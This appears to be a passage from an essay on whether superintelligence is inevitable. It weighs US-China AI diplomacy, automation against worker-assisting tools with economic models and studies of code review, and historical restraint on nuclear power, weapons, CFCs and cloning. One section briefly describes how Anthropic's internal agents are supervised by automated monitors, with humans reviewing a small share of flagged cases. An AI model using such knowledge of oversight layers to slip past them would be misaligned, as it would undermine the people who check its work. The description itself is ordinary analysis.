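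The 60-to-90-day wait is the most interesting of Amodei's ideas because it targets the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. If a generation of models took, say, six months, the wait could make it a third to a half longer. Developers could reduce the effect by continuing to work with their older models during the wait.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits, but firms that make many small custom models cannot. This is a fair objection to making every small firm pay for auditors, but a weaker one to a waiting period at the frontier, where the costs would fall mostly on the companies proposing it. A rule can also serve its sponsor's interests and still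 solve the problem, as in the game above, where both developers would ask for the fine because they gain from it.

The employees were more worried than their leaders' proposals suggest. Ya Libnan's reprint cites reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. If enough of them refused to work on the next model, they could slow a company down even without a law requiring it, but slowing the race would take refusals at several companies.

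### Washington and Beijing

The harder half of premise 3 concerns states, because no government can make another wait by fining it. President Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He and Xi Jinping had just met and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement, which describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a line for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House account refers to "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council's refers to AI. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary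 Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release as well. He also said that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

Six days later, his own government intensified the race. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Commerce Department set out to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. It began requiring licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted American companies. Beijing threatened countermeasures.

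Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader's safety can be applied to such controls. The controls increase America's lead, Δ, which would let American developers be more careful, but they probably also increase enmity, *e*. If both double, the leader is no more careful than before. And a larger lead makes developers safer only if they use it to improve safety, which a government that refuses to slow development isn't asking them to do.

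When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents this as a contrast between two approaches to governing AI. The contrast may be real, but a country that is behind has an interest in asking the leader to slow down. Xi's words would be stronger evidence of a different approach if China had offered to open its own data centres to inspection.

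The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This is a concession in principle, since a fully automatic weapon reacts faster than one that waits for an officer. But it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, only how their militaries use it. Neither government has accepted a limit on computing power or inspections by the other, and without something of that kind, each has to guess whether the other is holding back.

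Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that much of China's progress builds on American work, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the fear that China would race ahead during an American pause is exaggerated, at least if the pause is short. A longer pause would give Chinese laboratories more time to stop depending on American ideas.

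Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5–20%. If those odds are about right, there is at least an 80% chance that no verified deal between the two governments will break premise 3. Even if the plan succeeded, that would not refute the claim that superintelligence will arrive, because under the plan it would be built around 2040. But people would have over a decade to decide who controls it and what it is for, and many more countries and companies would have a share in it by then.

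## Whether AI must replace workers instead of assisting them

Even if nobody can stop the race, developers might still choose what they race to build. They could make tools that help people do their jobs, or agents that do the jobs alone. Premise 4 is that competition favours the agents.

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning rooms to argue that AI must eventually replace workers instead of assisting them. A company could give its cleaners better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, or it could build a robot that cleans a room by itself. However good the equipment is, each room still needs a person, so the number of cleaners limits the number of clean rooms. A factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once, without any cleaners. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning covers virtually every job. They accept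 that AI will assist people in the short run, but only because it can't yet do whole jobs.

The example leaves out what the robots cost. A hotel wants the cheapest way to clean its rooms, and it doesn't much care whether the method would work for a thousand hotels. If a robot costs $60 a room and a cleaner with a good vacuum costs $15, the hotel will keep the cleaner.

### How far a tool can go

The limit on tools is real, though, and we can state it exactly. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that must stay human, and suppose AI makes the rest *k* times as fast. Output per person then rises by a factor of

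1/(h + (1 − h)/k).

If people must still do the part of a job that takes a tenth of the time, making the rest ten times as fast gives 5.3 times the output, and making it a hundred times as fast gives 9.2 times. Even infinitely fast AI would give only ten times the output. This is Amdahl's law, which originally described how much a program gains from extra processors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit. As its model Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the slowest step.

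A tenfold rise in output per person would still be enormous, taking about 116 years at 2% annual growth. A country that stopped at this limit would be far richer than any today and would still need its workers. The limit therefore gives people no reason to abandon AI tools that assist workers, unless a rival no longer needs humans for the remaining tenth of the work.

The formula also assumes that people spend all the time they save on the part that only they can do. A programmer who used to review code for one hour in ten would have to review it all day. If she still reviews for only one hour in ten, and nothing can ship without review, output doesn't rise.

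But firms can change *h*. A manager who checks one item in ten instead of every item cuts the human share from 10% to about 1%, which raises the limit from ten times to about a hundred. Through changes like this, a firm could go a long way toward full automation without deciding to replace anyone.

### When a firm drops the person

Suppose an AI alone produces 1 unit a day, an AI and a person together produce 1.3 units, and each unit is worth *v*. The firm pays for the AI either way. The person adds 0.3 units, so the firm drops the person when the daily wage exceeds 0.3*v*. If a unit is worth $1,000, a person who costs $250 a day keeps the job, even though the AI alone could produce more than three quarters of their combined output.

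As AI improves, the value of a person's work depends on whether their contribution grows with the AI's output. Suppose AI alone now produces 10 units a day, and the price of a unit falls to $100 because supply has grown. A person who still raises output by 30%, perhaps by choosing what the AI should work on, adds 3 units, so their work is still worth $300 a day. If they instead add 0.3 units by doing a task the AI can't do, their work is now worth only $30 a day.

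The human contribution can also disappear. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a good player working with a computer could beat the computer alone. Today a human partner adds little or nothing to the best programs. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike running a school.

Rules can matter more than productivity. If a hospital can't legally sell a diagnosis without a doctor's signature, AI alone earns the hospital nothing, and the doctor is worth the whole 1.3*v*. Liability has a smaller effect. If a person prevents errors that would cost the firm 0.2*v* a day in damages, the firm will pay up to 0.5*v*. Such rules protect doctors better than programmers, because a patient usually needs a local hospital but a customer can buy software from a country with laxer laws.

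So agents outcompete tools only in jobs where the person's contribution is worth less than the wage and no rule protects the job. Determinists predict that nearly all jobs will eventually meet both conditions.

### The economists' replies

The oldest reply is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or inspect 10 houses, while a person can write 1 report or inspect 5 houses. The AI is better at both, but each house it inspects means ten fewer reports, while each house the person inspects means only a fifth of a report less. As long as there isn't enough AI to do everything, more gets done if people inspect the houses and the AI writes reports.

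A determinist can accept all of this and point out that it guarantees work but not a living wage. If an AI that inspects ten houses an hour costs $1 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents to inspect five. If the AI costs $100 an hour, because it is scarce and has better uses, the person can earn up to $50 for the same work. Wages therefore depend on how quickly companies can build more AI.

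Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, made this argument himself in a 2025 article that Luke Drago quotes in *Technocalvinism*. Barnett guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He reasoned that companies might add AI workers much faster than the machines and buildings that workers need, and that land and energy would eventually run short too, so each additional worker would add less output. He thought technological progress might keep wages up for a while but would probably slow down in the long run.

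Another reply is that some tasks will remain bottlenecks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, model software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. How much a flood of code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more code can make up for less human effort. If σ is below 1, even unlimited output from one stage raises the output of the next by a factor of at most

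(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when it gets 1% more to work with. They estimate σ at 0.25. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises the next stage's output by only 26%, and if θ is 0.9, it slightly more than doubles it. These limits are much lower than tenfold because the model holds human effort at the later stage fixed.

Determinists answer that bottlenecks attract investment. When code is plentiful and reviewers are scarce, a company that automates review will make a lot of money. Demirer and colleagues' limit disappears if AI can do every stage alone. The jobs most likely to survive are those where customers are paying for a human, such as a priest or a live musician. If machines made everything else very cheap, people might spend much of their income on such services, but someone would still have to provide that income.

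Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo emphasise that technology creates new tasks as well as automating old ones. David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Barnett responds by defining AGI as technology that can replace people in all tasks, including any that the economy creates later. New tasks couldn't protect workers if such a technology arrived, but that follows from his definition and isn't evidence that the technology will arrive.

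Until then, the share of work that needs people depends on how long AI takes to learn each new task. Suppose the economy creates new tasks equal to 1% of all work each year. If AI takes 30 years to learn each one, about 30% of work is always new enough to need people. If it takes two years, only about 2% is. AI that learns new jobs as quickly as people do would therefore remove most of the protection that new tasks give workers, even if the economy kept creating them at the same rate.

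In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson add that societies can influence which technologies get invented. They argue that taxes and research priorities have pushed companies toward automation, and that governments could push them back toward technology that makes workers more useful. In the example of the firm, if the employer pays a 25% tax on wages and none on AI, it drops the person when the wage exceeds 0.24*v* instead of 0.3*v*. Abolishing the tax would save the jobs of everyone whose wage lies between those two figures.

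Determinists answer that it wouldn't save anyone else. If people come to add only 0.01*v*, the government would have to pay nearly the whole wage to keep them employed, and it might as well give them the money. Determinists also say that a country that favours tools will fall behind one that doesn't. This is persuasive if agents are far more productive than tools. But if tools raise output tenfold and agents twelvefold, a country that stayed with tools would be slightly poorer than its rivals and could probably remain so for a long time.

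### Drago and the solar panel

Drago makes a fuller case for steering. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that work for individual people, so like Mechanize's founders he has a financial stake in the future he recommends. His example is renewable energy. For decades, solar power cost far more than coal. Governments subsidised it because they wanted an alternative to fossil fuels, and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them. Germany guaranteed generous prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese companies later built huge factories to supply the growing market.

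Over about four decades, the price of solar modules fell by roughly a fifth each time the world's installed capacity doubled. At that rate, a tenfold fall in price takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in capacity. Few private buyers would have paid for the early doublings. Drago says that renewables now produce close to half of the world's electricity, but they produce about a third. His figure is nearer their share of generating capacity. His main point still holds, because policy made solar power cheap much sooner than the market would have.

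He thinks that AI tools could improve in the same way. Workers who want to keep their jobs far outnumber companies that want to automate them, so toolmakers could have more customers and learn from them faster. He also notes that AI companies depend on very few researchers, one of whom Meta reportedly offered $1.5 billion. If enough of these researchers chose to build tools, the industry's direction might change. He wants them to do so soon, while ordinary people still have wages to spend on tools.

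The comparison with solar power has two problems. First, every part of a solar panel could get cheaper, but a tool needs a user who has to earn a living, and experience can lower the tool's price without lowering that person's wage. Second, cheaper solar panels did not make coal plants more efficient, but AI tools and agents run on the same models, so a model that improves a programmer's assistant usually also improves an agent that needs no programmer.

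Drago admits that tools may not stay competitive at every task. One of his proposals is to give each person an AI that has learned from their knowledge and earns money for them. Such an AI could replace its owner's labour completely. The proposal would change who receives the income from automation more than whether people work, but who receives the income may well be the more important question.

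*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, gives another reason to care about how full automation arrives. America, Canada and India all became independent of Britain, and the essay suggests that this was bound to happen. Canada's independence came slowly and peacefully, while India's displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Likewise, two countries could both reach full automation, one over fifty years and the other over five, and their workers would have very different lives in the meantime.

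### AI at work in 2025 and 2026

Counting the firms that use AI is the simplest way to follow its spread, but the count doesn't show whether those firms are replacing workers. Suppose the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the odds of a firm using AI kept growing at that rate, 90% of firms would use it about nine years later. But a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot would count the same as a bank that has automated its call centre.

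Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface involved automation, which often meant handing over a full task. Anthropic found that 52% of conversations on Claude's own website in November 2025 involved augmentation, in which the person and Claude work together, and 45% involved automation. Automation had been ahead in Anthropic's previous report, so the balance has not moved steadily in one direction.

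The difference between companies and individuals is unsurprising, since companies use the programming interface to build Claude into software that runs without a person operating it. It still suggests that firms will delegate whole tasks when they can. But delegating a task doesn't necessarily replace a worker, who may move on to other tasks, and some of the work might never have been worth paying a person to do.

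The best evidence on output comes from software because programmers leave detailed records. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

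Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a similar gap between activity and output. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python code among over 30 million commits. By their estimate, AI wrote 29% of new functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

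These results are evidence against the claim that AI had already replaced programmers by early 2026. People still had to decide what to build, review it and release it. But the results can't show that people must always do this work. In Demirer and colleagues' model, today's agents don't help with review or release, and a tool that did would raise final output by more than an equally powerful tool that only writes code.

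*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what one company did when human review became the bottleneck. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

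The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. After accounting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI raised the number by a factor of 1.46. Two other methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company was also close to an ideal case, because it set no limit on AI spending per developer.

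Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company filled most of the gap with AI:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Any AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

This supports the determinist's answer about bottlenecks. When people couldn't keep up, the company automated much of their work within months and dropped some of the human checking, like the manager in the example who inspects fewer items. But engineers stayed busy, because there were so many more pull requests. The number that a person reviewed more than doubled, and the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds.

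Total output also grew faster than output per developer, which implies that about 50% more people were contributing code, some of them perhaps managers who had returned to programming. In this company, AI replaced much of the reviewing without reducing the number of people who wrote code. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, but slow-growing faults might take years to appear. These first ten months can't settle whether the company will eventually need fewer engineers.

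The software company StrongDM goes further, instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans," according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Some developers described in the same study think people must remain accountable at every step. If StrongDM's products prove as reliable as its rivals', customers will have little reason to pay for human review. A serious failure could instead lead insurers or governments to require it.

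*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by the AI developer Anthropic, introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on over 90% of the work, but it does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

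The index shows that people can move very quickly from doing research to supervising it, but not that Anthropic needs 26% fewer researchers. The rise from 1% to 26% also doesn't measure how hard it will be to remove the supervisor. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risk.

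Supervision is already largely automatic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Software checked every action, and a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People received about 50 of the most serious cases a week, or one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts. People therefore do a very small share of this review, though the engineers who assign the tasks also check the results.

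METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published an outside check on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR reports that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain about it.

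## When societies have held a technology back

People have sometimes refused a technology they knew how to build. Barnett and colleagues accept this but think most refusals were easy. In their view, restraint works only when a technology has a good substitute, or when its advantages are small or slow to arrive. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams also produce electricity at a similar cost. Human cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think nuclear weapons are the fair comparison with AI, because nothing else came close to their power and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

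A country that refuses a technology gives up only the difference in value between that technology and the next best substitute. If nuclear power is worth $100 billion a year to a country and gas would be worth $95 billion, refusing nuclear power costs $5 billion a year, even though doing without electricity would be ruinous.

But Drago objects that the test is circular. If we infer that a technology lacked a decisive advantage because nobody developed it, no act of restraint could count against determinism. We can avoid this by first asking who wanted the technology and what they expected to gain, then asking who stopped them and for how long.

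### Cloning and nuclear power

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Some infertile couples and bereaved parents wanted human cloning, and a few doctors offered it. Most scientists opposed it because cloned animals often died before or soon after birth. Britain, Japan and many other countries made it a crime to clone a person. The United States never passed a federal ban, and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning was not binding. Still, nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person exists.

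Barnett and colleagues' explanation works well for governments. A state that cloned its best physicists would wait about 25 years for adults who might not choose to become physicists. The explanation works less well for private buyers, since people pay to clone dogs and champion polo ponies where law and custom allow it. But most infertile couples had safer options, such as donated eggs or sperm. Cloning primates also proved difficult. The Chinese scientists who announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018 needed 79 embryos to get two healthy animals. The ban has therefore had few serious challengers, so Barnett and colleagues are right to give it little weight.

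Nuclear power had much richer supporters. American electricity companies wanted it because a reactor runs day and night without smoke. In the early 1960s, local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California, and movements like theirs grew into national organisations. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, finds that these organisations could not defeat nuclear power directly in national politics. Instead, regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American companies have completed no reactor begun after 1978 and before 2013.

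AI Impacts estimates that under different rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal and about the same as gas. If new reactors replaced coal for a fifth of U.S. electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, Americans would save $16 billion and avoid about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution each year. If the reactors replaced gas, Americans would save almost no money but still avoid about 2,000 early deaths a year.

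So determinists are right that substitutes made this restraint affordable. Even the $16 billion is only about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. The deaths it caused were a greater harm than the expense, and most of the people who died did not know the restraint had put them at risk.

Other countries had the same technology and made different choices. France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italy held a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, closed all four of its plants by 1990, and remained a rich country. Every country that wanted nuclear power got it, but countries did not converge on using it. AI may yet weaken the restraint on nuclear power, because its demand for electricity has prompted what Guerra and Khlaaf describe as a slew of efforts to fast-track nuclear plants.

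### The bomb

According to Bleek's *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, 31 countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The bomb offered protection against invasion, and few governments have ever had a stronger reason to want a technology.

When only four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy warned in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, counts nine today in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

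Comparing Kennedy's forecast with what happened probably exaggerates what restraint achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to describe a frightening alternative, and he was predicting what would happen if diplomacy failed. But technical difficulty can't explain most of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, because about thirty countries developed the capacity to build a bomb between 1939 and 2012 and only ten of them built one.

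Several things have kept most countries from having nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most states to do without the bomb and to accept inspections. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Sweden gave up its own after a long domestic argument. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* leaves Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine off the list of countries that gave up the bomb because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons on their territory, although people often include them.

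Many of the countries that held back from building nuclear weapons were allies of the United States, which promised to defend them with its own. A determinist could rightly call this promise a substitute, but governments created it by signing a treaty. If even the most powerful weapon in history had a substitute, Barnett and colleagues' category of technologies with "unique, irreplaceable capabilities" may be smaller than they think.

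Nuclear weapons are still an imperfect comparison with AI. They produce nothing, so going without them doesn't slow a country's economic growth. Advanced AI might make its users both richer and stronger, and an ally's promise of protection would make up only for the missing military strength.

Restraint was also much weaker among the countries that already had the bomb. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and all nine were modernising their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired the following month. Determinists can fairly say that nobody stopped the bomb from being built, but most countries never adopted it, and a world with 25 nuclear powers would probably have been much more dangerous.

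### A treaty without inspectors

Biological weapons looked like a cheap way to kill people over a large area. The United States developed them for over two decades, until President Richard Nixon ended the programme in 1969. Germs act slowly and the wind can blow them back. America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had little interest in encouraging a weapon that poor countries could afford. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force in 1975, and no government now admits to having any.

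The treaty did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that worked on germ weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives Soviet biological weapons research as its best example of a government breaking a norm in secret.

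The Soviet programme is evidence against trusting promises that nobody can check. It also poses a problem for the determinist test. These weapons offered little that nuclear weapons didn't, but the Soviet Union built them anyway, partly because many of its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Restraint can therefore fail even when a weapon offers little advantage. But the other members of the treaty were not forced to copy the Soviet Union, as they might have been if the weapons had been more useful.

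### Ozone and sonic booms

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable and nonflammable, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals. They later strengthened it into a ban, and every member of the United Nations joined. The world has since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

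The ban on CFCs is the most successful case of restraint. Determinists can say that substitutes made it possible, but the threat of a ban helped create those substitutes and so made the ban affordable. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s because customers wouldn't pay more for them. It resumed the work when regulation looked likely. Subsidies played a similar role in Drago's example of solar panels.

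The treaty also made staying out less attractive. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and rich members helped poor ones pay for new equipment. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had started rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

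Britain and France built Concorde, a supersonic airliner, for prestige and jobs as well as to carry passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. Boeing planned a larger American supersonic airliner with public money. Opponents of the noise and the expense persuaded Congress to stop paying for it in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over American land. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. They flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered a supersonic flight since.

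It is hard to know how much of this was restraint. Concorde used so much fuel per passenger that it might have remained a luxury even without the ban. But the ban closed routes across America that might have brought a manufacturer enough sales to develop a cheaper aircraft. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban. If supersonic airliners return, a determinist can say that opponents only delayed them, though the delay will have lasted decades.

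### Tokugawa Japan's guns

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. Warlords wanted them because soldiers could learn to use a gun much faster than they could learn to use a bow. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how the Tokugawa shoguns, who had won the civil wars, confined gun-making to a few licensed workshops and let the sword regain its former standing. In his account, Japan gave up guns for more than two centuries, until Commodore Perry arrived.

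Historians of Japan have doubted much of this story. The shoguns restricted guns but never abolished them. Lords kept their arsenals, and the historian David Howell has described how farmers used large numbers of guns to protect their crops from wild boar and deer. Armies bought fewer guns mainly because they needed fewer after the last major campaign of the civil wars ended in 1615. The Japanese kept the guns they had but made few of the improvements that Europeans made while fighting each other.

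Tokugawa Japan is a weak example of people renouncing a weapon they still wanted. It is better evidence for Bostrom's point about singletons, because the shogun was protected by the sea and had no serious rival within Japan.

### Presses, spinning machines and codes

Barnett and colleagues also list failed attempts to control technologies. Catholic monarchies tried to restrict the printing press in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries through licensing and censorship, but Protestantism kept growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that even a government can't read them, but the software spread over the internet.

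Catholic monarchs are a fairly weak example of rulers holding back the printing press, because they used presses themselves and wanted to control only what others printed. In Spain and Italy, where the Inquisition enforced censorship, Protestantism almost disappeared. In the Ottoman Empire, the first press to print Turkish books in Arabic script opened in the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans had forbidden printing or readers and scribes simply preferred manuscripts.

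The other two examples are stronger. Samuel Slater, an English mill worker, memorised the design of a spinning machine, sailed to America in 1789 and had a copy running by the end of 1790. Britain did not fully repeal its export ban until 1843, when other countries already had industries. In the 1990s, the American government couldn't stop the spread of encryption either. It spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, who had written the encryption program PGP, but never charged him. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials unlock encrypted telephone calls, but hardly anyone bought it.

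In all these failures, a government tried to stop other people from using a technology that it kept using itself. Britain kept its spinning machines, and American spies kept using encryption. The failures therefore leave open whether countries can agree to do without a technology, since none of them tried. They do show that a design is very hard to contain once it fits in a person's memory or on a disk. A trained AI model is a computer file, so a powerful one would also be hard to control after its developer has published it.

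### How the collections were made

Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment, which is useful because a handful of cases can support almost any theory. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that many people at the time thought some of these technologies were inevitable. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, drew up plans for a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. In England, investors apparently neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

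Some of these cases may not be restraint. The list includes electric cars, which were about as popular as petrol cars in America around 1900 and then declined, supposedly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel objected that poor batteries are a much simpler explanation, since the energy that batteries can store for their size or weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. The list also calls the Tokugawa policy a 250-year ban on firearms, but the farmers Howell describes had guns during that period.

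AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is a shorter list, but its researchers have studied three of the cases more closely: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. They haven't investigated the other dozen or so. Geoengineering could mean spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and cost only $1–10 billion a year, but opponents have prevented even small experiments. In human challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards seldom allow them. AI Impacts suggests that this is partly because regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good.

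These sums are enormous, but it is often unclear who would have received them. A vaccine company would not have earned trillions of dollars by ending the pandemic a month sooner. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their customers directly. Most of geoengineering's benefits also lie in the future, so governments have not yet had to resist them.

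The way researchers found these cases also limits what we can learn from them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* found its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work, and then chose promising examples. Such a list can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds, because it leaves out failed attempts. Barnett and colleagues' list has the opposite bias. Every list is also biased towards determinism, because the only record of a weapon that nobody built may be in an archive, while the atomic bomb is widely known.

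A fairer test would start from an old forecast, such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Researchers could identify the innovations that proved feasible, find which of those someone tried to stop, and count how many attempts worked. Until someone does this, nobody will know whether restraint usually fails.

### What separated success from failure

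The cases suggest some conditions that make restraint easier. The entries below are rough judgements, and "capable actors" means those who could have developed or made the technology at the time.

| Technology | Advantage to a user | Substitute | Capable actors | Could others see a violation? | Agreement on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other fertility treatment | Some laboratories | Only if somebody talked | Wide |
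| US nuclear power | Moderate | Coal and gas | A few large firms | Easily | Little |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection | About thirty states | Often | Fairly wide |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Other weapons | Many states | Rarely | Wide |
| CFCs | Moderate | New chemicals | A few dozen firms | Yes, in the air | Wide after 1985 |
| Supersonic airliners | Small | Ordinary jets | Three or four projects | Easily | Fairly wide on noise |
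| Encryption | Large | None | Any good programmer | Hardly ever | Little |

We can't work out from seven cases how much each of the five conditions matters. But encryption was the one clear failure, and all five conditions worked against restraint there. Nearly everyone agreed about the harm of biological weapons, and their advantage was doubtful, but a major power still cheated where others couldn't see. Nuclear weapons offered a very large advantage, yet most countries held back because other countries protected them and inspectors could often detect a secret programme. It seems that only several other conditions together can offset a strong temptation.

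### The conditions applied to AI

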